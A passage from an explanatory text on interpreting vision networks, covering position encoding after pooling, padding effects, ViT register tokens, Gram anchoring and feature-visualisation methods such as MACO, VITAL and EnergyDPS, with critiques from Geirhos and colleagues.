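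If the hypothesis is right, some channels in the last layer of a network like ResNet-50 respond to an arrangement, such as fur above grass, rather than to one thing at one place. A bright cell in such a channel's heat map may mark the boundary between the fur and the grass. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, a striped 3 × 3 kernel combines different channels from the rows above and below, which are 32 input pixels away in ResNet-50's last grid.

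### Position after global average pooling

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether position can survive global average pooling. They placed each small photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of objects, in one cell of an otherwise black grid. A network based on ResNet-18 then predicted either which cell the photograph was in or which object it showed.

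They built two versions. In GAPNet, the last convolution has one output channel per possible answer, and global average pooling turns each channel directly into a score. For a 7 × 7 grid there are 49 channels, and the network can learn to make the first respond only to photographs in the top left cell. PermuteNet pools an ordinary set of channels, shuffles the resulting numbers at random and passes them to a linear layer. The results with zero padding were:

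| Grid | Location, GAPNet | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the order of the channels encodes position, while information about the object depends much less on that order. Their GAPNet shows that a network can retain position after averaging over the grid. However, they trained it to report location, so its perfect score does not show that an ordinary classifier learns to retain position.

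The contrast between position and object is weaker than the bottom row suggests. Shuffling also reduced object accuracy, by 9 to 17 percentage points across the grids and types of padding tested. On the 7 × 7 grid, the network also has more locations than objects to choose from (49 versus ten). On the 3 × 3 grid, where the numbers are almost equal (nine and ten), PermuteNet was better at locations (78.8%) than at objects (73.6%).

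Shuffling the channels probably does more harm when there are more possible answers. If the order changes with every image, a linear layer can't give different channels different meanings, so it can rely only on their total. A network can still encode a label in that total, for instance by making it low for cats and higher for dogs, but fitting 49 distinguishable levels into one number is harder than fitting nine or ten. This could explain much of the fall from 78.8% to 21.4% without any special link between position and channel order. A fairer test would use as many objects as places.

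Their experiment on networks trained for other purposes is more relevant to ordinary classifiers. They froze two ResNet-18s, one trained to classify ImageNet and the other trained for segmentation (labelling every pixel), and trained only a 1 × 1 convolution on the last grid, followed by averaging. Both steps are linear, so the result is the same as averaging first and then applying a linear layer to the channels. Location could be decoded from both networks, but much less well after shuffling. An ImageNet classifier's averaged channels therefore contain some information about position, at least for a small picture on a black background, even though the classifier wasn't trained to report it.

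To see whether a network uses this information, Islam and colleagues looked for channels that change when the image is mirrored. If *z* is a channel's average over the grid, its score is

average over images of | *z*(image) − *z*(mirrored image) |

They tested DeepLabv3, a network built on ResNet-50 that labels street scenes pixel by pixel. They measured mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The intact network scored 74.0%. Setting the 500 highest-ranked of its 2,048 channels to zero reduced the score to 64.7%, while setting 500 random channels to zero reduced it to 70.5%.

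Mirroring also reverses shapes, so a car facing left ends up facing right. Two other rankings that mirrored the kernels gave a similar pattern, which makes the reversed shapes a less likely explanation. Channels with large activations also tend to have large differences, and silencing them would probably do more damage whatever they encode. Comparing them with random channels doesn't control for activation size.

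A comparison between the two sides of the image is less open to this objection. Islam and colleagues ranked channels by whether they responded more to scenes with pedestrians on the left or on the right. Silencing the top ten "left" channels lowered the score for the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while silencing the top ten "right" channels lowered it by 0.08. The effect is small, but it suggests that some channels are tied to one side of the scene. If a channel responds mainly to people on the left, its heat map could be dark on the right even when people are there.

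### How padding marks the borders

A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so information about position has to come from another source, such as padding. For example, if a row of five 1s is padded with a zero at each end, a kernel of three 1s outputs 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, because it covers one of the zeros at each end. A second identical layer gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The value at each position now depends on its distance from the border, even though the input was uniform. With an asymmetric kernel, the values could also differ between left and right.

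Earlier work, which Islam and colleagues summarise, decoded position from frozen networks and identified zero padding as a significant cause. It isn't the only cause, because GAPNet also located every photograph perfectly when the padding reflected the image at the border or repeated its outermost values. In the toy row, those rules would only add more 1s, so nothing would mark the border. A likely explanation for GAPNet's result is that the rules copy nearby content, so the padding depends on where the photograph is.

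In a 7 × 7 grid, 24 of the 49 positions lie on the border. A 3 × 3 kernel centred on any of these covers some padding, and when receptive fields are wider than the image, padding can also affect the other 25. Bright or dark edges that recur in the heat maps of many photographs may therefore be an effect of padding. Feeding the network a uniform image is a simple check, because any variation across the map must come from the network and its padding.

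### Keeping a finer grid

If shrinking the grid pushes position into the channels, one remedy is to shrink it less. ResNet-50 starts each of its last two stages with a stride of 2. *Dilated Residual Networks* (Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser, 2017) removed both strides, so the last grid has 28 × 28 positions instead of 7 × 7. Removing the strides alone would also reduce the receptive field, so the paper compensated with dilation, which spreads the cells of a kernel apart. With a dilation of 2, a 3 × 3 kernel samples every second position and spans 5 × 5 positions with the same nine weights. Most of the last stage uses a dilation of 4.

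They compared each original network with its dilated version on ImageNet. To locate an object, they removed the final averaging, applied the classifier at every position and fitted a box around the positions where the predicted class was strongest. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was above 0.5.

| Network | Classification error, 7 × 7 | Classification error, 28 × 28 | Localisation error, 7 × 7 | Localisation error, 28 × 28 |
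|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 28.0% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 58.7% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 22.9% | 55.7% | 54.0% |

The finer grid helped every time without adding weights, but the network applies those weights at many more positions, which takes up to sixteen times as many multiplications per layer. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of finer detail from that of more computation.

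ResNet-50's localisation also improves only modestly, by 1.7 percentage points for sixteen times as many positions. Some of this gain may come from better classification, since a box for the wrong class doesn't count. Dilation increases the last layer to about 1.6 million activations, more than ten times as many numbers as in the photograph.

The map is finer because neighbouring positions are centred 8 pixels apart instead of 32. Each position's receptive field is as large as before, so the evidence for a small bright cell may still have come from a large patch. Dilation can also add a pattern to the map. If one position in a row is active, a kernel of three 1s with a dilation of 2 produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Yu and colleagues saw such grids of dots in their class maps, and removed them by replacing an early max pooling with convolutions and adding less dilated layers at the end. The repaired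 version of ResNet-18 had a localisation error of 52.3%, lower than the dilated ResNet-50's, although its classification error was higher (24.9% against 22.9%).

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, make the class map part of the architecture. They assign each class a fixed group of channels in the last layer, and the class's raw score is the average of that group over all positions. They prove that averaging the group's maps gives the same result as Grad-CAM, a heat map that weights each channel by how strongly the class score depends on it. The resulting map shows exactly how much each position adds to the raw score, but not which pixels influenced the values at that position.

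### Positions that stop describing their own patch

Even in a vision transformer, whose grid never shrinks, some positions in the later layers contain little about the patch they started from. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) noticed this when maps from DINOv2 showed isolated bright spots in empty backgrounds. The activation vectors there were about ten times as long as the others (the length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared activations). In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of positions had these long vectors, or about six in a 16 × 16 grid.

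These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. They occurred mostly where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a plain sky, and more often near the border than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from single activation vectors:

| Information recovered from one vector | Ordinary position | Outlier |
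|---|---|---|
| Its place in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The pixels of its patch (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet class of the whole image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft model in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |

An outlier holds less information about its own patch and, in the aircraft test, far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses positions with redundant content as working memory. A heat map of such a layer could therefore show strong evidence for an aircraft in a patch of empty sky. If the colours represent vector length, a few outliers can also make all other positions look uniformly dark.

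To test the idea, they retrained networks with a few extra learned vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. The network can use registers during its computation and discards them at the end. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the grid. In a network with one register, aircraft could be identified from the register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from outliers in the network without registers. Ordinary positions hardly changed. A linear model recovered their place in the grid with 66.3% accuracy without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers therefore seem to take over the role of the outliers without otherwise changing what the grid contains.

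The effect on practical tasks varied. DINOv2's segmentation score on the ADE20k dataset rose from 46.6 to 47.9. LOST, a method that looks for objects without labels, improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% of images on one dataset. But with OpenCLIP, a network trained on images with text, LOST's score fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests and extended them to other networks. In the largest DINOv2 model the gap was even bigger: grid position was predicted with 45.5% accuracy from ordinary vectors and 7.6% from outliers. The paper also reported outliers in small models, whereas the original study had found them only in large ones. In two other small networks, predicting the ImageNet class from a single outlier was about 10 percentage points more accurate than predicting it from an ordinary vector.

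The pattern did not hold in transformers that shrink their grid. In Swin-S, outliers were slightly better than ordinary vectors for reconstructing pixels. In PVT-b2, their grid position could be predicted from them with 100% accuracy, though a perfect score could mean that outliers always occur at the same place. Baxevanakis and colleagues also point out that a bright spot in an attention map, which shows how much the classification vector draws on each position, need not be an outlier. DINOv2's large model had bright spots where the vectors were of normal length. A reader should therefore check the length of a position's vector as well as its attention before ruling it in or out.

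*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of units that add very large values at those positions. Adding registers to an already trained network at test time gave results comparable to training with them, so retraining may not be necessary.

### Patch vectors that degrade during long training

Registers remove the unusually long vectors, but patches can lose local information even when their vectors are of normal length. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights and four registers for a million steps. ImageNet accuracy, measured on the classification vector, improved throughout, but segmentation, measured on the patch vectors, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

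The vectors stayed about the same length, but their directions changed. Siméoni and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a compact, sensible region. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to it. The patch vectors had also become more similar to the classification vector. In a heat map that colours patches by similarity, scattered bright cells may therefore reflect information about the whole image that many patches share, rather than a resemblance between their contents.

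Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the same network as a reference. Let X be a table with one row per patch, each row being that patch's activation vector scaled to length 1. Then X·Xᵀ, called the Gram matrix, contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. For a 256 × 256 image with 16-pixel patches, it has 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. The extra training loss is

‖X·Xᵀ (current network) − X·Xᵀ (earlier network)‖²

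This loss constrains only the similarities between vectors, so applying the same rotation to every vector would not change it. The network can therefore keep learning new features while the pattern of similarities stays close to the earlier one. Siméoni and colleagues added the loss after a million training steps, and segmentation improved substantially within 10,000 more. Reference networks from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps was harmful.

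Patch similarities can improve without all local information returning. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of local information separately. For appearance, they tested how well a linear decoder could recover colours, edges and textures from a patch's vector. For matching, they enlarged a small crop of an image and checked whether its patches were most similar to patches from the corresponding region of the full image. They trained transformers of four sizes with and without iBOT, the part of DINOv2's and DINOv3's training in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches.

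In the two smaller models, iBOT reduced matching accuracy in the last layer by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points but left appearance about as easy to decode. In the two larger models, it improved matching by 3.3 and 4.0 points but worsened all six measures of appearance in the last layer. A similarity map with clean outlines from a large model is therefore good evidence that its vectors distinguish regions, but weak evidence that they still contain colour and texture.

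The effect of Gram anchoring also depended on model size. In the base model, it raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, or to 40.8% when the first reference network had been trained without iBOT. In the large model, using a first reference network trained without iBOT improved all six measures of appearance but made matching less accurate. Appearance was still harder to decode than in the same large model trained without iBOT.

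## Images made to excite a unit, and why they get harder to make in deep layers

A heat map shows where a channel is active in a photograph, but not what the channel responds to. Collecting the photographs that excite it most can help, but if they all show dogs on grass, the channel may respond to the fur, the grass or both. Feature visualisation instead optimises an image from scratch to excite the channel, so anything that appears in it should be there because it raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* gives this as a main advantage over searching a dataset, since optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause.

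The drawback is that an optimiser also finds patterns that excite the unit but never occur in photographs. Much of the research on the method has tried to exclude them.

### From noise to an image

The procedure is the pixel search used for inversion, except that it raises the activation of a chosen unit instead of matching the activations of a photograph. Starting from random noise, it repeats three steps:

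1. Run the image x through the network and read off the chosen activation, f(x).
2. Compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased slightly.
3. Move every pixel value a little in that direction: x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.

The network's weights stay fixed. In a toy example, the image has two pixels, p₁ and p₂, and the unit's activation is 2p₁ − p₂. At (0.1, 0.2), the activation is 0 and the gradient is (2, −1). A step with η = 0.1 changes the image to (0.3, 0.1) and raises the activation to 0.5. In a real network, the gradient changes with the image, so the program recomputes it at every step. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps per image, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000.

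### Why the plain version produces noise

In this basic form, the procedure usually produces fine-grained static that excites the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. Such images seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Researchers only partly understand why the static forms, but strides and pooling seem to be an important cause.

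Suppose a kernel of three 1s moves along a row of pixels, two pixels at a time. Every second pixel lies in two windows and the rest lie in one, so the gradient of the summed outputs is 1, 2, 1, 2 along the row. Each optimisation step therefore brightens every second pixel twice as much as its neighbours, which produces stripes unrelated to what the kernel detects. In two dimensions the result resembles a checkerboard, and each further strided or pooling layer can add a coarser one.

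One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the inversion prior, but this also weakens real edges. Transformation robustness, which shifts, scales or rotates the image slightly at random before each step, is more selective. If the toy row shifts by one pixel, its gradient becomes 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, and the average over many shifts is 1.5 everywhere, so the stripes disappear. An eye or a patch of fur still excites the unit after a small shift, so it stays in the image. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5° and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

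The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine stripes. With the Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts a coefficient z for each wave. Broad waves are much stronger in photographs, so each z is multiplied by a fixed weight w, larger for broad waves, to get the wave itself. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is w times the gradient for the wave, and a change in z changes the wave by w times as much. Plain gradient ascent therefore moves each wave in proportion to w², so a fine wave with a tenth of a broad wave's weight grows a hundred times more slowly. The recipe uses the optimiser Adam, which evens out the step sizes, so the ratio there is probably closer to ten. A similar change of variables removes the correlation between the three colours.

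Fine waves can still form if the gradient keeps reinforcing them. It is unclear whether the Fourier version only speeds up the search or also changes the final image. *Feature Visualization* reports that the images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not converged.

### What each objective does with position

The same procedure can target different parts of the activation cube. Below, h(i, j, c) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j, and h(i, j) is the whole activation vector at that position.

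| Target | Quantity to maximise | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | h(i, j, c) | Fixed in advance |
| Channel | average of h(i, j, c) over all i and j | Averaged away |
| Layer ("DeepDream") | sum of h(i, j, c)² over all i, j and c | Summed away |
| Activation vector v | (h(i, j) · v) × (cosine similarity of h(i, j) and v)ⁿ | Fixed in advance |

The channel objective is the most common, and it is the default in Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation. Lucent's *Native Objectives* documentation page describes it as the mean activation over the H × W grid. On a 7 × 7 grid, the mean is 1 whether a single position has an activation of 49 and the rest have 0, or all 49 positions have an activation of 1. The objective doesn't distinguish these cases, so the image can't show where in a photograph the channel usually responds. Every position also adds to the mean, so the search tends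 to fill the image with copies of the feature. An image tiled with dog faces therefore need not mean that the channel detects many dogs.

The neuron objective changes only the pixels in the neuron's receptive field. In early layers, the result is a small patch surrounded by untouched noise. In the last layers, the whole image can change, so the neuron's position is harder to see. The random shifts blur the position further because they add up to 24 pixels, more than the 16-pixel spacing of InceptionV1's 14 × 14 grid.

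The layer objective amplifies the activations already present in the layer. The derivative of h² is 2h, so an activation of 10 gets ten times as much weight in the image update as an activation of 1. The result depends heavily on the starting image and gives a general impression of the layer rather than describing any one unit.

The last objective in the table comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* and targets a particular mixture of channels. Suppose v = (1, 1), an equal mixture of two channels. An image that produces (10, 0) has a dot product of 10 with v, while one that produces (4, 4) has a dot product of only 8, although its mixture is exactly right. Their cosine similarities with v are 0.71 and 1. With n = 2, each dot product is multiplied by the square of the cosine similarity, which gives scores of 5 and 8, so the image with the right mixture scores higher.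 Two is the default power in the software library Xplique, whose documentation page is also called *Feature Visualization*. A higher power gives still more weight to direction over size.

The target can also be a class. The class score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) works better as a target than the probability, because the probability can rise without any added evidence for the class. If two classes both score 5, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to 2 raises the other class's probability to 95%.

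### What changes with depth

Images for early layers are comparatively easy to make and read. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, Zhu and Cangelosi describe edges and fine textures in the first layers, then honeycombs, grids and spirals, then fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. These are their own readings of selected images, but most studies of convolutional networks describe a similar progression. Images for later layers are harder for three reasons.

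Receptive fields grow with depth, so a unit in a deep layer can respond to a whole arrangement of parts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives an example from InceptionV1. In layer mixed4c, sand and water have separate activation vectors that both support the class "sandbar", but by mixed5b a single vector combines them. An image optimised to excite a unit that responds to such a combination has to get several parts right at once.

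The gradient also passes through more layers on its way to the pixels. The recipe from 2017 needed about a dozen transformations for older networks such as VGG, and according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, no number of transformations makes it work on modern networks. They averaged the Fourier spectra of images optimised for the classes of a vision transformer and found far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. They didn't see this excess in VGG. Uneven coverage by strides can't be the whole explanation, because every pixel in a standard vision transformer lies in exactly one patch. (The method also failed on a network trained to play a video game, a case that belongs with factorisation.)

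Finally, some units respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A single optimised image may show only one of them or an unreadable blend. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. The term describes each image by how strongly every pair of channels is active together, summed over positions:

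G(a, b) = Σ over i, j of h(i, j, a) · h(i, j, b)

It then penalises the cosine similarity between the images' G matrices. For unit 143 of mixed4a, a single image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. Dataset photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. Rewarding difference can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ.

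### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

If the trouble is too much energy in the fine waves, a direct solution is to forbid it. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues fix all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and let the search change only the phases. In their method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), r holds the magnitudes, φ the phases, F⁻¹ the inverse Fourier transform and τ a random transformation. The search looks for

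φ* = the φ that maximises the average over τ of f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))

Changing the phases alone is enough to draw an image. An edge forms where the crests of many waves line up along a curve, and people rely mainly on phase to recognise objects. Because the search can't strengthen fine waves, it needs no penalty term and only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover 25% of the image on average.

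Fel and colleagues tested class images for two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and for ResNetV2, a revised ResNet. Plausibility is how far the generated images are from real photographs of the class, measured in the network's layers. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better for both. Transfer is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged here over the six classifiers used. Fel and colleagues measured all the scores themselves, including those for the Fourier method.

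| Network | Plausibility, MACO / Fourier | FID, MACO / Fourier | Transfer, MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

The gain in transfer is large, but FID barely improves for ResNetV2. In an experiment on FlexiViT, removing the random crops raised MACO's FID from 208 to 299, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the crops. With no transformations, MACO had a better plausibility score than the Fourier method (707 against 736) but a worse FID (325 against 313). The class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 as the images got less natural, so exciting a unit conflicts with resembling a photograph.

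MACO also produces a transparency map, which averages the pixel gradients over the search and fades out areas where the average is small. The map shows which parts of the generated image are important, but not where the feature occurs in photographs. Fel and colleagues point out that a network may rely on patterns that photographs rarely contain, and that giving the image a natural spectrum could hide them.

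### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference images, rather than one that maximises an activation. They use 50 references in their experiments. The references are random photographs of the class when they visualise a class, and the image patches that most excite the unit when they visualise a unit inside the network.

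The comparison sorts each channel's values in the generated image and in the reference, then gives each generated value the reference value of the same rank as its target. Suppose one channel has the values 5, 1, 9, 3 at the four positions of the generated image, and 0, 2, 8, 0 in a reference. The targets are then 2, 0, 8, 0, and the channel's loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. With several references, the method averages their sorted lists first. The total loss sums the channel losses over all channels and layers and adds small penalties for large pixel values and for differences between neighbouring pixels.

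Sorting discourages tiling, because a channel that is active at two positions in photographs should be active at about two in the generated image. Sorting also discards where those positions were, so a cat's ear could end up below its eye without changing that channel's loss. Görgün and colleagues report lost local detail and unrealistic structure in some images, notably one of a Persian cat, and trouble with complex scenes such as ambulances.

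Photographs that excite a unit also contain things that don't affect it. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation before sorting, multiplying it by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit. If a unit detects ears, this removes the grass that often appears with them. The standard class images don't use relevance. For the class "agaric", a mushroom, the standard image shows the whole plant-like form, while the version with relevance concentrates on the cap and its colour. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise, but the cap is closer to what the network uses.

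Görgün and colleagues tested five networks and used CLIP, a separate network trained on images with text, to classify each image. The scores below are the percentages of images that CLIP classified correctly. They ran all the methods themselves, including MACO.

| Network | Photographs | VITAL | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
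| ConvNeXt-base | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

MACO does far worse here than in Fel and colleagues' tests. ResNet-50 itself assigned only 29% of MACO's images to the intended class, whereas other classifiers had recognised 91% of those made for ResNetV2. The networks and settings differ, and raising the resolution alone from 224 to 1,024 pixels lowered the 29% to 2%. Neither set of numbers is a neutral comparison. VITAL also has an advantage because it uses 50 photographs of each class, while MACO uses one average spectrum for all classes. VITAL's images for ViT-L/16 even scored higher than real photographs, which suggests that the test favours images with a typical appearance.

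Görgün and colleagues tested whether generated images excite 90 units inside ResNet-50 as strongly as the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. They used AUC, which is 0.5 when the images and photographs excite the unit equally. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO try to maximise the activation, but their images usually excited the unit less than the photographs did, probably because the transformations and the fixed magnitudes limit the activation they can reach.

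### Sampling many images instead of finding one

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that even a well-regularised optimum is a poor example of what a unit responds to, because the most probable image can look nothing like a typical one. For example, in random static where every pixel value follows a bell curve around grey, the single most probable image is plain grey, yet no sample looks plain grey.

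They therefore ask for a whole distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of interest. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where β depends on m. For example, suppose 90% of photographs have an activation of 0 and 10% contain a wing and have an activation of 3. With β = 1 the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 · e³ ≈ 2.0, so wings appear in 69% of the samples. With β = 0 nothing changes, and as β grows, the samples concentrate on the strongest activations.

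In place of p, EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of s for that estimate, and uses the gradient to adjust the unfinished image slightly. The diffusion model needs no retraining, but the many steps take more time and memory than MACO does.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on one layer of a convolutional DINOv3 network. They targeted 100 features from a learned dictionary, each a direction in activation space rather than a single channel, and tuned every method to reach a similar activation. DiffExplainer, the third method, searches for a text prompt whose generated images excite the feature. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column is the average clarity rating from four people on a scale of 1 to 4.

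| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

These scores again come from the paper that introduced the method, and they cover a single layer. The quality measures favour anything a good image generator produces, so they are weak evidence about the feature. The clarity ratings are more relevant, but a clear image can still mislead if the generator supplied the content, as with the sharp decoders used for inversion.

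In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second goal, agreement with a fixed text prompt, and increased its influence while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The images changed completely. Very different images can therefore excite the same feature about equally, so which one is produced depends on something besides the feature. In EnergyDPS it depends on the diffusion model, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

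### Whether the images describe normal behaviour

All these methods assume that an image made for a unit reveals how the unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it does not. They took InceptionV1 and added a small circuit around one of its class units, F, which responds to feathers. The circuit also uses D, a unit for donuts, and E, a classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during optimisation. With a large constant k, the new output unit A works like this:

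B = ReLU(D − k · E)
C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))
A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During optimisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient therefore leads only towards donuts, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit and shuffled all the visualisations, while top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a hand-made filter.

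A second trick, in ResNet-50, needs no classifier. It adds units with a threshold that no training photograph reaches. For instance, if photographs never push such a unit above 20, a bias of −20 keeps it inactive, but an optimised image that reaches 60 would activate it and let it dominate the optimisation. With these units added, all 512 channels of a layer produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change. The trick relies on optimised images exciting units much more than photographs do. The AUC scores above suggest that heavily regularised images may not do so, and the trick might therefore work less well on them.

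Both tricks require someone to alter the network, which matters for an outside auditor but rarely for a researcher studying their own model. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made images for its class units with the 2017 method and compared the activations in every layer with those of real photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An image made for "cat" therefore excited the cat unit through largely different processing from a photograph of a cat.

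The low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are a bigger problem, because the method supposedly reveals object parts there. The test covers only one network, one method and class units, so it doesn't establish how well MACO or VITAL would do.

Their more general theoretical argument is that knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations, and exactly which images produce them, is not always enough to predict its activation for a new image. Suppose two units take the same two pixel values, each from 0 to 1, as input. One computes 0.9p₁ + 0.1p₂ and the other 0.1p₁ + 0.9p₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with only the first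 pixel white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its two extremes is guaranteed to do better than guessing the midpoint. No method can even guarantee to tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Assuming that the unit is monotonic or convex doesn't help. A guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input, and partly possible for functions that change slowly at a known rate. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often the extremes mislead readers about ordinary trained units. They also don't cover readers who combine the extremes with photographs at many levels of activation.

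The later methods avoid parts of this objection. VITAL's standard class images don't follow the gradient of the class unit, so the donut circuit shouldn't divert them. VITAL also matches activations in the middle layers, which should make its images more similar to photographs there. But a high score on the similarity test would then partly result from that matching, and the content comes from photographs that someone has already chosen. EnergyDPS samples many images instead of searching for one maximum, so the theorem about extremes doesn't apply to it directly, though its samples still depend on the diffusion model.

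Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset photographs. For the fur unit in mixed4a, checking what else excited it turned up the spoon. This check has limits, since others have shown that someone with access to a network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

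## Showing a whole layer: by position, by channel, by neuron, and averaged over many images

An optimised image shows what a channel responds to in general, while an activation measures how strongly the channel responds to one photograph. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever in InceptionV1, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each activation with the optimised image of its channel and sorts the pairs by activation. The reader then sees pictures resembling a floppy ear, a snout or fur instead of channel numbers. The article calls such a list a semantic dictionary.

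Pictures preserve distinctions that words would lose. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels that seem to respond to ears with different droop, length and surroundings. But the dictionary depends on the quality of its pictures, and a single picture can mislead when a channel, such as unit 55 of mixed4e, responds to several unrelated things.

A complete dictionary for one photograph would need an entry for every neuron in the layer, so a readable display has to merge or drop most of those entries.

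### Three slices of one photograph

| Slice | Items in mixed4d | What an item shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 196 | Where the network detected something | Which channels detected it |
| Channel | 528 | Which feature the network detected | Where the feature was |
| Neuron | 103,488 | Both | Nothing, but there are too many to read |

To show the layer by position, the article optimises one image for each activation vector and arranges the images in a 14 × 14 grid. For the Labrador, the mixed3a grid shows mostly edges, while the mixed4d grid shows more complex shapes and parts of objects. The images reveal little about how strong the activations are. For example, the vectors (4, 2) and (8, 4) have the same mixture of channels, so they would give much the same image. A second version of the grid therefore scales the area of each image by the length of its vector, so the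 images are smaller where the network detected little.

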